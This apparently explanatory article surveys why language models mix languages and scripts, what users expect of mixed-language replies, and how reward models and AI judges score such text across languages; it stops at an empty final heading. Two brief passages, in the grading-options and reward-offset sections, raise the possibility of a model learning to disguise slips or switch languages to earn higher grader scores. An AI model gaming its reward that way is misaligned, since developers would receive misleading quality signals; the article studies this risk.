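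Suppose that ‖h‖ is 10 and the next word should be the Korean 약. Its embedding has a norm of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.50 with h, which gives a logit of 10 × 1.0 × 0.50 = 5.0. The Chinese 药 fits less well, with a cosine of 0.42, but its norm is 1.3, so its logit is 10 × 1.3 × 0.42 = 5.46. If these are the only two candidates and the temperature is 1, the model writes 药 about 61% of the time. Dividing each logit by the token's norm leaves 5.0 for 약 and 4.2 for 药, which raises the probability of 약 to about 69%.

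Lowering the temperature makes this error more likely. At 0.3, the probability of 药 rises from 61% to 82%, because a low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token. In Marchisio and colleagues' example of the quick brown fox, the English word was the most likely token, so a low temperature helped.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the stray token ranked first when Qwen3-8B translated into languages that don't use Latin script. They examined "confusion points", steps at which the tokens the model might sample include one in a different language from the previous token. The stray token ranked first at 56.74% of these points, so always taking the top token would not have prevented the switch there. A token in the right language was among the top three at 99.29% of the points, so even when the stray token ranked first, one in the right language was almost always second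 or third.

They also checked which scripts have the largest embedding norms in five open models. The table gives the percentage of each group's tokens whose norms are in the top 5% of the whole vocabulary. If script made no difference, every figure would be close to 5%.

| Model | Latin | Chinese and Japanese | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.61 | 10.74 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.50 | 6.52 | 0.07 |
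| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.95 | 4.38 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.04 | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| GPT-OSS | 7.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the Qwen models, Chinese and Japanese tokens are overrepresented among the long embeddings, and the smaller scripts have almost none. This would favor a Chinese word over a Korean or Thai one. But in Gemma 3, Chinese and Japanese tokens are less well represented than the smaller scripts as a group, and in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, none of them is in the top 5%. GPT-OSS has the same vocabulary as GPT-5, including the advertising phrases. If Chinese tokens also lack long embeddings in OpenAI's closed models, embedding length doesn't explain the Chinese gambling slogans.

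The table shows only that tokens in widely used scripts tend to have longer embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly at one confusion point in Qwen3-8B. When they divided out the norms and recalculated the candidates, the stray tokens dropped out of the top ten, so the norms had put them there at that step.

They warn that norms explain only some of the mixing. English and Chinese tokens both have large norms, so a difference in norms can't explain mixing between those two languages, or between two languages whose tokens both have small norms. The two Chinese lines in the English math trace therefore need another explanation.

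Because of this gap, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, called a gate, instead of simply dividing by the norms during generation. The gate predicts from the model's hidden state which groups of scripts could come next. As its training targets, they used the model's own top candidates after adjusting for the norms. As the model generates text, the software blocks Chinese, Japanese or Latin tokens if the gate rules them out, but it always allows the script of the previous word. In translations by Qwen3-30B, the share of responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 1.0% to 0.0%, and the share with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%.

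The gate's success is good evidence that the hidden state already contained enough information to choose the right script. It doesn't show how much of the mixing the norms caused, because the gate blocks a token in the wrong script regardless of why it scored highest.

### What models pick up from training text

Li and colleagues note that people mix languages more in speech than in writing, so a model has relatively little natural code-switching to imitate in pretraining. They gave 500 competition math problems, in English and in Chinese, to Qwen2.5-32B, a model with no training beyond pretraining. It switched languages on 14.8% of the Chinese problems and on none of the English ones. Mixing therefore doesn't require preference tuning or reinforcement learning, although training on correct answers can raise the rate much further.

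The difference between the two languages suggests that the amount of training text matters. English mathematical text is plentiful, and English terms are common in Chinese technical writing, while Chinese terms are rare in English technical writing. Wang and colleagues take a similar view. Traces mix most when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese, so they suggest that models use English, and to a lesser extent Chinese, as pivot languages for reasoning. They also suggest that DeepSeek's distilled models mix more than the models they started from because the traces used to train them were probably mostly in English and Chinese. This is a guess, since DeepSeek did not publish the languages of that data.

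Li and colleagues read the output of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, and found four kinds of language switch. The most common was a short phrase in the other language, like "undefined" in a Chinese sentence. They attribute these switches to precision or brevity, which is plausible for "undefined". It is less convincing for another of their examples, "相似 triangles" in an English trace, because the Chinese word means "similar", which is neither long nor obscure. Chance, or Chinese geometry problems in the training text, could explain that switch equally well.

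In the second kind, the model switched to English for a technical term, such as "Pythagorean identity" or "polynomial long division" in a Chinese trace. Li and colleagues think the model may not have room to store specialist vocabulary in several languages. A simpler explanation may be that these terms appeared far more often in English in its training text. A bilingual mathematician might switch in the same way, and a reader who knows the subject would probably understand.

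The third kind of switch involves format, as when the model interrupted its Chinese with "wait a minute" or ended a Chinese solution with the heading "Final Answer". Fine-tuning examples are a plausible cause, since a model that has imitated thousands of solutions with an English heading will probably reproduce it. Li and colleagues also consider that phrases for checking one's own work may have emerged during training without aligning well across languages. If the examples are the cause, this kind of switch would have little to do with how the model reasons, and translating the examples' headings should remove it.

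The last kind was a complete change of language when the model got stuck. While reasoning in Chinese, the model would write that there might be a mistake in the problem, begin a new sentence with "perhaps" and continue in English. Li and colleagues suggest that the model might be clearing its mind or looking for cues in the other language, but add that it often still failed to solve the problem. These switches tended to occur on harder problems, so the failures don't show that switching did any harm.

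The four kinds of mixing describe what one model wrote, and the causes given for them are interpretations. A grader might still have reason to treat the four kinds differently. Removing an English heading would probably do no harm, but replacing "undefined" with an ambiguous Chinese word might make the text somewhat less clear.

### Looking inside the model

A model builds its hidden state in layers, each adding to the output of the one before. Normally, only the last layer's output is used to score tokens. Researchers can use a technique called the logit lens to apply that scoring step to an earlier layer's output and see which tokens the model would produce if it stopped there.

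Nie and colleagues used a refined version of the technique on Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English when the prompt is in another language. For prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, they listed the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer. When an answer switched to the wrong language, they examined the step just before the first wrong-language token. English dominated the early and middle layers in both successful and failed answers. In successful answers, tokens in the user's language overtook English in the last few layers, while in failed ones English remained dominant.

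They next looked for the neurons, or small computing units, that contributed most to the wrong token. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the logarithm of that token's probability:

importance = log p(token with the neuron) − log p(token without it)

For example, a neuron that raises the probability from 20% to 25% scores ln(0.25 / 0.20), or about 0.22. The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The measure may exaggerate this concentration somewhat, because it captures a neuron's direct effect on the output but misses an early neuron's effect through later layers. In a version of Llama 3 8B that another developer had tuned on many languages, most of the same neurons mattered much less.

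The evidence so far is correlational, but Nie and colleagues also ran two interventions. In the first, they replaced only the first wrong-language token in each faulty answer with the token that the multilingual version produced. This raised the average line-level pass rate over 15 languages from 36.5% to 68.9%. Russian improved from 28.0% to 78.6%, but Turkish only from 33.0% to 50.0%. A single token can therefore determine the language of much of what follows. However, the multilingual version scored 96.8%, so the original model often returned to English after the correction.

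In the second experiment, the researchers edited 100 neurons out of the 14,336 in each layer. This substantially reduced language confusion without damaging the model's general abilities. For most languages, the reduction was about as large as the one from multilingual tuning. This is the strongest evidence so far that particular parts of a model cause language confusion.

The result covers one fairly small model, trained mainly on English, and one kind of error, in which answers drift into English. The model's successor, Llama 3.1 8B, passed almost every prompt on the same benchmark. The study does not cover Chinese characters in Korean answers or language switching in long reasoning traces.

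Wang and colleagues examined the hidden layers of reasoning models with the original logit lens, grouping the tokens by script instead of by language. The mix of scripts in the hidden layers closely matched the mix in the written traces, with a consistent lean toward Latin script. They conclude that language mixing reflects the model's internal preferences.

That conclusion is reasonable but goes a little further than the evidence. The last layers produce the trace, so their scripts are bound to resemble it, and a match there is weak evidence about causes. Agreement in the middle layers is more informative, but Latin script could mean English, French or Turkish. The text already written also shapes the hidden states, so a switch to English in the trace could itself cause the Latin tokens in the hidden states that follow. To find out which causes which, researchers would have to alter the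 hidden states of a reasoning model, much as Nie and colleagues edited neurons, and see whether the language of the trace changes.

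## What users and developers ask of mixed-language answers

Bilingual users often like a chatbot that mixes their languages, but they object when it replies mainly in the wrong one. The evidence for both comes from small groups of people, and every language pair studied includes English. It is therefore more useful for grading a Hindi-English chat than for judging how much a stray Chinese character matters in a Korean answer.

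### Ratings of a chatbot that mixes Hindi and English

In *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (2020), Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues had 91 people in India chat with what looked like an ordinary chatbot. Software of the time mixed languages badly, so three trained linguists produced the replies. They translated each message into English, passed it to Mitsuku, an English small-talk chatbot, and rewrote its reply with the amount of Hindi a program specified. For example, "I'm here to talk when you need a friend" became "I'm here to talk jab aapko dost ki zaroorat ho".

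Every participant first used a version that replied in English. Then 46 used a version that mixed languages in every reply, and the other 45 used a "nudge" version, which started in English, added a little Hindi, and backed off if the user didn't mix too. On seven-point scales, participants rated the mixing versions higher than the English version for conversational ability (an average of 5.28 against 4.46) and for talking like a human (5.24 against 4.39). In their comments, 53% indicated that the mixing had improved their opinion, and 13% indicated that it had worsened their opinion. The complaints included awkward sentences and too much mixing.

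The English version always came first, so some of the gain could come from participants getting used to the task. Bawa and colleagues chose this order because meeting a mixing chatbot first would have changed what people expected of the English one. A bigger problem for graders is that no version replied entirely in Hindi, so participants may have liked having some Hindi rather than the mixture. The conversations were also small talk, and Bawa and colleagues note that people mix less on technical topics. The study is good evidence that mixing doesn't put most such users off, but weaker evidence that they prefer it to a good answer in one language.

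Bawa and colleagues recommend nudging when a developer doesn't know the user's preferences. The ratings alone hardly support this. Among the 64 participants who mixed languages themselves, the nudge version averaged 5.38 for human-likeness and the always-mixing version 5.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better argument is that nudging lets users who dislike mixing stop it by not joining in.

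Some similar work covers Spanish and English. *Understanding Code-Mixing in Controlled Dialogues* describes 587 text conversations between fluent bilinguals and a system that mixed the languages in several styles. *Speaker Information Can Guide Models to Better Inductive Biases* (Ostapenko, Wintner and colleagues, 2022) cites early experiments in which users preferred systems that switched languages over systems that didn't or that switched less naturally.

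In their own experiment, they trained models on 56 recorded conversations in English and Spanish to predict whether the next word would be in the other language. Adding a description of the speakers, including their age, country and usual amount of switching, raised accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. So the text of a conversation alone doesn't fully show how a particular person mixes languages. Mixing can also vary by place among people who share the same two languages. Bawa and colleagues mention that Spanish-English speakers in San Diego and Barcelona mix differently, and they warn against generalizing from their Indian participants.

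### Which mixtures sound natural

A user who likes mixing may still dislike a clumsy mixture. Winata and colleagues had native speakers rate mixed-language questions that GPT-5.2 wrote, with 100 questions per language in four versions each. On a five-point scale, naturalness averaged 3.88 when the sentence followed the grammar of the non-English language and borrowed English words, and 2.99 when it followed English grammar.

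The grammar seems to matter separately from the amount of mixing. The Korean questions differed in both, scoring 0.25 on the researchers' mixing index with Korean grammar and 0.60 with English grammar. But the Bengali questions scored 0.60 with either grammar, and in Bengali script their naturalness was 4.58 with Bengali grammar and 2.85 with English grammar.

A Spanish-speaking rater disliked questions that began "In which año did" ("in which year did"), where the two grammars clash. In Korean, switches inside a fixed phrase, such as "patch 노트" ("patch notes"), sounded wrong to raters. Hindi speakers usually type casual mixed messages in Latin letters, so a well-formed mixture in Hindi script can look out of place. A grader that treated Latin letters in a Hindi reply as errors would penalize the usual way of writing such messages.

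Only 17 people rated the 12 languages, and nine of the languages had a single rater. Questions with English grammar averaged 1.09 in French and 4.38 in Hindi, but we can't tell whether that gap comes from the languages or the raters. The preference for the other language's grammar is better supported, because it appeared in all 16 combinations of language and script. Still, the raters judged how natural questions were, and a user might accept an unnatural phrase in an otherwise helpful answer.

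### The reply language people expect

Oh and colleagues found 335 conversations that mixed Korean and English in a public collection of chatbot logs, and only 45 of them specified a reply language. To learn what people expect when no language is specified, they recruited three native speakers of Korean and three of English, all with at least a basic command of the other language.

The annotators imagined that they had written each prompt, chose the main language they would expect in the reply, and rated how bad a reply in the wrong language would be. "Trivial" meant no inconvenience, "uncomfortable" meant accepting the answer but specifying a language next time, and "critical" meant rejecting it and asking again. They rated a mismatch uncomfortable or critical for more than 92% of questions that inserted words from one language into the other, and for over 90% of prompts that gave an instruction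 in one language and material in the other.

Those percentages describe fairly clear cases, because Oh and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least two annotators agreed about the reply language. They also turned writing requests into questions, because annotators in a pilot often disagreed about such requests, and their expectations depended on whether the prompt used the English or the Korean word for "essay". The study had only six annotators, all from one university, so it can't show how common such unclear cases are.

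These results are compatible with the Indian study, because the annotators were choosing the main language of a reply and their instructions allowed words from other languages. Oh and colleagues likewise don't count a technical term kept from the prompt as an error.

Models often didn't answer in the language the annotators expected. When a question had English grammar and some Korean nouns, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro replied in English less than a quarter of the time. They were able to reply in English, since every model tested almost always used the language it was told to use. Without that instruction, models tended to follow superficial cues, such as the share of Korean letters in the prompt and the language of its last word. Telling them to choose a language before answering didn't reliably help, because they often chose the wrong one and mostly kept to it.

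Training can help models answer in the expected language if the examples focus on language choice. Oh and colleagues built 1,079 preference pairs in which the chosen response was in the expected language and the rejected one was not. Training the open model OLMo 3.1 on these pairs raised its pass rate on questions with English grammar from 57% to 66%.

General preference tuning was associated with a different problem, stray characters from unrelated scripts such as Russian or Japanese. In the same family of models, these characters appeared in 0.24% of Korean answers from the base version, 7.77% after preference tuning and 10.25% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues consider such intrusions critical failures, but neither their annotators nor the participants in the other studies rated any, so we don't know how much a single stray character bothers a reader.

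### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. A model should follow a user's instruction to "reply in Turkish" unless OpenAI or the application's developer has ruled it out. Text that the user quotes has no authority, so a pasted email containing the words "reply in French" shouldn't change the language of the answer.

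Guidelines rank lowest, and context can override them without an explicit request. Replying in the prompt's language by default would work well as a guideline, because when someone asks in Korean for a revision of an English email, the model could still write the revision in English.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what the user wants.

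For reply language, that means judging by context, which the models in the Korean-English tests did badly. Examples of difficult cases might help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle hard ones.

The 2025 version also covers reasoning. OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of the hidden chain of thought, partly because the chain of thought may include content that would break the rules for answers. The document's definition of the chain of thought does not specify a language. DeepSeek, by contrast, rewarded a model for keeping its reasoning in one language and cited human preference as the reason.

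### Four ways to score language

A developer who wants a grader to take account of all this has roughly four options.

The strictest option is to **fail any answer that contains a foreign word**, much as the word-level check in the Language Confusion Benchmark is meant to do. This rule costs little to run, gives the same result every time, and doesn't require guessing what the user wanted. A model also can't get a slip past it by making the slip seem deliberate, as it might learn to do with an AI judge. Where legitimate foreign words are rare, catching nearly every intrusion may be worth wrongly failing some answers.

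A grader could also **ignore language** and score only whether the response is correct and useful. An answer that mixing makes hard to understand should already lose points for being less useful, so a separate penalty would count the same fault twice. This rule also avoids the errors of language-identification software. The Indian study gives it some support, since 34% of participants indicated that mixing had not affected their judgment. The seven participants who found the mixing chatbot's replies irrelevant, but not the English chatbot's, rated the mixing chatbot less human-like.

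To **match the user's own usage**, a grader would allow the languages the user has used, mixed in roughly the same way. It can judge this from the conversation alone. People adapt to each other's speech like this, and Bawa and colleagues found that users who felt the chatbot was reciprocating their mixing more often called it natural. This is only a correlation, and users who liked the chatbot may have answered both questions more generously.

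The last option is to **judge by context** whether each switch suits the user and the task. The main argument for it is that the other rules can't distinguish the helpful gloss 약(藥) from the intrusive 药. Its weakness is that a person or a model has to judge each switch.

Oh and colleagues added a rule about context to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. On questions with English grammar and Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate rose from 22% to 97% and GPT-5.1's from 24% to 41%, but Qwen 2.5's fell from 75% to 26%. These models were choosing a reply language, and grading someone else's reply may be easier. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a written rule will make every model a good judge of context.

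### The rules applied to four cases

In the first case, a user in Delhi writes "Kal interview hai, koi tips?" ("I have an interview tomorrow, any tips?") and the model replies "Pehle company ke baare mein research kar lo" ("First do some research on the company"). The second is the Korean sentence about medicine that contains the stray 药. In the third, someone asks in Chinese about programming a neural network, and the answer recommends Python and ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the fourth, the model is given the English math problem from the start, writes two lines of reasoning in Chinese, and then answers in English.

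| Case | Fail any foreign word | Ignore language | Match the user | Judge by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi-English reply to a user who mixes | Fail | No penalty | Pass | Pass |
| Korean answer with 药 | Fail | No penalty | Fail | Fail |
| Chinese answer naming ReLU and Python | Fail | No penalty | Pass only if the user named them | Pass |
| English answer to the math problem | Pass | No penalty | Pass | Pass |
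| Chinese lines in its reasoning trace | Fail | No penalty | Fail | Depends on the trace's purpose and readers |

In the Delhi case, the strict rule is hard to apply because the user wrote in both languages, and either could be the foreign one. Some words also belong to both. Bawa and colleagues treat "school" as a borrowed word that is now part of Hindi, and a strict grader would need a list of all such words. If the grader failed the mixed reply anyway, training would push the model toward pure Hindi or pure English. The Indian ratings suggest that many users would like a pure English reply less than a mixed one, and nobody in that study tried pure Hindi replies.

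The stray 药 is the only case that every rule except ignoring language would penalize. Scoring usefulness might still catch it if the grader were a Korean reader who didn't know the character. An AI judge that reads Chinese as easily as Korean could give the sentence full marks.

If we change the answer to 약(藥), the standards no longer agree. The gloss fails under the strict rule and under the rule of matching the user, who wrote no Chinese characters. Judged by context, it would pass if 약 might otherwise be read as "approximately". Context wouldn't justify every gloss, though. Oh and colleagues found that models overuse bilingual notes when a prompt mixes languages, and a Korean answer that explains every other noun in English or Chinese characters is tiresome to read.

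The programming answer shows how a rule of matching the user's language can go wrong. The rule allows "ReLU" in the answer if the question contained it, but fails the same answer if a beginner asked only for a suitable function, even though the beginner needs the name more. Penalizing that answer in training would favor the Chinese term 修正线性单元 ("rectified linear unit"), which is correct but won't match the name in most code. An exception for technical terms would solve this, but it wouldn't cover an English speaker who asks how to say "thank you" in Japanese and gets ありがとう.

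Matching a user's usage also requires a sensible definition of that usage. A program that copied the proportions of each script in the prompt would repeat the mistake GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro made with Korean nouns in English questions. It would do even worse with a Korean instruction followed by a long English article to summarize, because the article would outweigh the instruction. The annotators' expectations suggest looking first at the grammar of the question, then at whether the user wants the material explained or rewritten.

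For the math problem, the answer passes under all four rules, and the results differ only if the grader also reads the trace. The strict rule and the match-the-user rule would then penalize a correct solution for two lines that the user may never see. The preference studies can't show whether this penalty is right, because they covered questions, conversations and replies, but not reasoning.

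## Tests of reward models and AI judges on mixed-language text

Reward models and AI judges usually score an answer higher than a copy of it with stray foreign words, but they often get such pairs wrong. In *MM-Eval*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found that five reward models chose the clean answer 71% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There seems to be no similar test of useful mixing, such as a gloss or a mixed-language reply to a user who mixes languages. Graders also score the same content differently in different languages, and the usual checks can't reveal this.

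### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model gives each response in a training pair a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into the probability that response A is the preferred one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response people preferred. Here it would be 0.31 if they preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B.

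Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so training on pairs never fixes the zero point of the scale. Now suppose that a score has two parts, the quality q of the content and an offset b that depends only on the language:

r = q + b(language)

If A and B are in the same language, the offset cancels, and the difference in scores is q_A − q_B. If they are in different languages, the difference is (q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B).

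For example, suppose an English answer has a quality of 1.3 and a Greek answer has a quality of 1.0. Without offsets, the English answer scores 0.3 higher, and the formula gives it a 57% chance of being preferred. If the offset for Greek is 0.5 higher than the one for English, the Greek answer scores 0.2 higher, and the English answer's chance falls to 45%.

The same cancellation allows offsets to persist through training. When every training pair is in a single language, changing b shifts both scores equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not directly correct b.

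### What pairwise accuracy misses

Developers usually check a grader by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. For *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 English preference pairs into each of more than 20 languages, and had people check the translations. Accuracy was lower on the translated pairs than on the English ones, by an average of 3% for AI judges and more than 8% for trained reward models.

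So graders rank answers less reliably outside English. But the two responses in each pair are in the same language, so these accuracies would not change if a grader raised or lowered every score in that language by a fixed amount, however large.

The cancellation is useful for some purposes. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had the European language model EuroLLM-9B write 64 answers to each prompt. They scored the answers with a reward model trained only on English preferences, though its base model was multilingual. They then paired the best answer with a much lower-scoring one and trained EuroLLM on the pairs. They did this separately for seven languages. Average benchmark scores rose in five of them, by 0.2 to 3.6 points, and fell slightly in English and Spanish. A smaller model's scores hardly changed.

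That is roughly what one would expect if the reward model's offsets cancel and it ranks answers within each language decently. It isn't proof, since Zhang, Basirat and Elliott didn't measure how well the model ranked answers in each language, and all the languages use the Latin script.

They also trained on pairs whose responses could be in different languages. This worked best when the prompt was in the language of the preferred response. The other arrangements made the model worse in most languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. Offsets don't cancel when the two responses' languages differ, so responses in a language with a high offset could win too often.

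### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, looked for offsets directly. They gave the M-RewardBench translations and the English originals, 23 languages in all, to four reward models and four AI judges. The judges, which included Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, rated each answer from 1 to 5. The prompt and the answer were always in the same language.

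All eight evaluators gave significantly different average scores to different languages. The judges' average was 3.71 for Hindi and 3.20 for Italian, and the reward models scored Greek highest and English lowest. The evaluators largely agreed on which languages scored highest and lowest, but they agreed less on the exact pattern, and the correlation between some pairs of evaluators was close to zero.

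The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. Zhou and colleagues ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and by their average reward model score. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.81, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings and 1 means identical ones. The relationship was weaker for the judges.

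Differences like these matter when a developer uses a fixed score cutoff, for example to filter out unsafe answers. Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff at the median score for each evaluator and type of question, then applied it to every language. For the reward models, the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted languages reached 43 percentage points on difficult chat questions and averaged 33 across all question types. Even where pairwise accuracy was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

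The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of the safety answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One of the questions was why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model correctly ranked an answer that challenged the premise above one that agreed with it. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed the cutoff only in Ukrainian.

When used as judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, with gaps of 14 to 33 points. Zhou and colleagues call both frontier models, but the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of them and may behave differently.

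Subtracting each language's average score cut the average gap for reward models from 33.4 to 11.6 points. This is equivalent to setting a separate cutoff for each language, but such cutoffs fail when software can't correctly identify the language of mixed text.

Subtracting each language's average score always leaves an average of zero, so it removes the variation between languages' averages in any set of scores. Zhou and colleagues also take this removal as support for a constant offset, but it would happen whether or not the offset were constant. The remaining 11.6 points show that language does more than add a constant.

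### Higher scores or middling ones

Zhou and colleagues also measured the offsets using only the rejected response in each pair, because the scores of rejected responses were more spread out. Their results show that graders are lenient toward bad answers in Hindi or Greek, but not how they treat good ones.

Son, Yoon and colleagues had evaluators score good and bad answers in 122 languages. The good answers were reading-comprehension tests, and the bad ones combined a passage, a question and answer choices from different tests. In languages with less web text, the bad answers scored higher and the good ones lower.

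Some errors were extreme. Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, gave one valid test a 5 in English but a 1 in Malayalam. It gave a jumbled test a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, with praise for how well the passage supported the question.

To describe this, the formula needs a second language-dependent term, a, that stretches or compresses quality:

r = a(language) × q + b(language)

Suppose that a good answer has a quality of 2, a bad one has a quality of −2, and b is zero. In English, where a = 1, they score 2 and −2. In a language where a = 0.5, they score 1 and −1. The good answer loses a point and the bad one gains a point, so adding or subtracting a constant can't correct both scores. Someone who looked only at the bad answer would wrongly conclude that the grader adds a point for that language.

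The data from Zhou and colleagues may show the same compression. Even after they subtracted the averages, the reward models' scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that graders give higher scores when they are uncertain. Their main measure of uncertainty is the total surprise of an answer:

surprise = −Σ ln p(token)

Here p is the probability that the reward model's underlying language model assigns to each token. For one Llama-based reward model, the average surprise was 3,603 for English answers and 9,441 for Hebrew ones. Across the 23 languages, average surprise and average score had a Spearman correlation of 0.81. Measures that don't use token probabilities, such as disagreement among five judgments of the same answer, also rose with the score.

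But uncertainty doesn't fully explain the scores. For one of the four reward models, the correlation between surprise and score was not statistically significant. After Zhou and colleagues accounted for surprise, an answer's language generally still helped to predict its score. On chat questions, the relationship between surprise and score mostly reversed within a single language, so that more surprising answers scored lower.

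The compression of scores suggests a simpler explanation. A grader that can't tell good answers from bad ones in a language may give them all middling scores, which alone would raise the scores of bad answers.

Translation could also play a part, since a poor translation might hide the flaws in a bad answer. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues report using Google Translate and then having people check the results.

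Extending these results to language mixing takes a further step. A reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer, so the offset may depend on both languages. If we write it as b(prompt, answer), whether the model favors an English reply to a Korean question depends on

b(Korean, English) − b(Korean, Korean)

Zhou and colleagues measured the second term and b(English, English), but not the first term. They warn that reinforcement learning could teach a model to earn higher scores by changing languages. That could happen unless the reward model penalizes the mismatch heavily enough to prevent it.

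### When both responses are mixed

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested whether AI judges keep their preferences when the language of a comparison changes. Yin started with LLMBar, a set of 419 English instructions with two responses each, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. Yin had GPT-4.1 Mini translate the instructions and responses into Chinese, and also rewrite them in a mix of Chinese and English. The model was told to preserve every error, because correcting the worse response would make the original label wrong.

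Four judges then compared the responses in each version: GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also compared the better English response with its Chinese translation. The judges made each comparison in both orders, for a total of 13,408 judgments.

The judges' preferences on the Chinese and mixed versions differed from their preferences on the English versions in 10.7% to 14.4% of cases. All four judges were most accurate in English. With a tie counted as half right, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 78.8% in English and 73.0% on mixed text, and DeepSeek's was 90.5% in English and 88.9% on mixed text.

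Judges are unstable even without a change of language. Swapping the order of two English responses changed the outcome 12.1% of the time on average, so language mattered about as much as order. The two problems compound, since swapping the order of mixed-language responses changed 18.1% of outcomes. The changes between languages weren't just random, because significantly more choices went from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct.

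Faulty translations may account for some of the changes. When Yin left out 19 items flagged by an automatic check, the rates fell slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%. The check was for mechanical problems such as missing text or numbers, and no bilingual reader checked the whole set for errors in meaning.

The four judges showed no general preference for English. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of the comparisons between an English response and its Chinese translation, and when they did choose, all four picked Chinese more often. But Yin had told them not to favor any language. These comparisons don't show whether the judges would prefer a reply in the right language to the same reply in the wrong one, as they should in ordinary grading.

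The mixed-language comparisons can't show whether judges penalize mixing either, because both responses were mixed. But judges were less reliable on mixed text, so they may also be less reliable when comparing replies in a Hindi-English chat.

### Mixed answers against clean ones

Part of the MM-Eval benchmark tests more directly whether graders penalize mixing. Son, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o answer prompts in seven languages, then edited the answers or threw out the poor ones. GPT-4o then made a corrupted copy of each answer by inserting words from other languages, and the researchers checked that each copy resembled real language confusion. This gave 1,203 pairs in which a grader should choose the clean answer.

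| Grader | Type | Clean answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | Judge | 97.6% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 87.8% |
| OffsetBias 8B | Reward model | 84.2% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Reward model | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 (0125) | Judge | 82.6% |
| URM 8B | Reward model | 75.5% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Judge | 72.7% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | Reward model | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Judge | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 69.2% |
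| Prometheus 2 7B | Judge | 64.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judge | 53.7% |

GPT-4o chose the clean answer only 69% of the time, even though it had inserted the foreign words itself. General skill at judging didn't guarantee success on these pairs. The Self-Taught Evaluator was almost perfect on them but agreed with human preferences on only 63% of ordinary chat pairs, about the same as Skywork-Reward and URM and lower than every other grader in the table. All these graders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

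The results don't show whether graders penalize mixing itself. Random foreign words also make an answer clumsier and harder to understand, so a grader could choose the clean copy for its fluency. The results also don't measure the size of the penalty. A grader that deducts 0.01 points for every mixed answer would be right on all 1,203 pairs, even though a tiny improvement in content would outweigh that deduction. A grader that deducts 10 points would also be right on every pair, but it might reject an excellent answer over one stray character.

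Evidence from naturally occurring errors is harder to interpret. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, collected Korean answers from 31 language models and had people rate them from 1 to 5. A sample of the answers included 149 with unwanted non-Korean text. On these 149, several judges' scores differed from the human ratings in a way that was unusual compared with the full set. The researchers conclude that judges fail to penalize unwanted language properly.

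Answers with stray text may also have had other faults, especially if they came from weaker models. The smaller judges were generally too generous to poor answers, so the stray characters may not have caused the judges' errors. Having the judges also score a clean copy of each answer would have shown whether they did.

Son, Ko and colleagues also report that Prometheus 2 tended to favor Korean answers containing English. They compared it with Mistral, the model it was built from. The text averaged 766 English characters in cases where Prometheus was wrong and Mistral was right, and 673 in the opposite cases. This modest difference could reflect longer answers as much as a bias toward English.

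Another of their experiments suggests that judges may overlook very small insertions. A person added false information to good Korean answers, and GPT-4o mentioned the error in only 1 of 34 cases when it affected a single word, compared with 4 of 7 when it affected a paragraph. A Chinese character in a Korean sentence is easier to spot than a plausible false fact, so judges might notice 药 more often. MM-Eval doesn't report accuracy by the number of inserted words.

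### What preference tuning does to mixing

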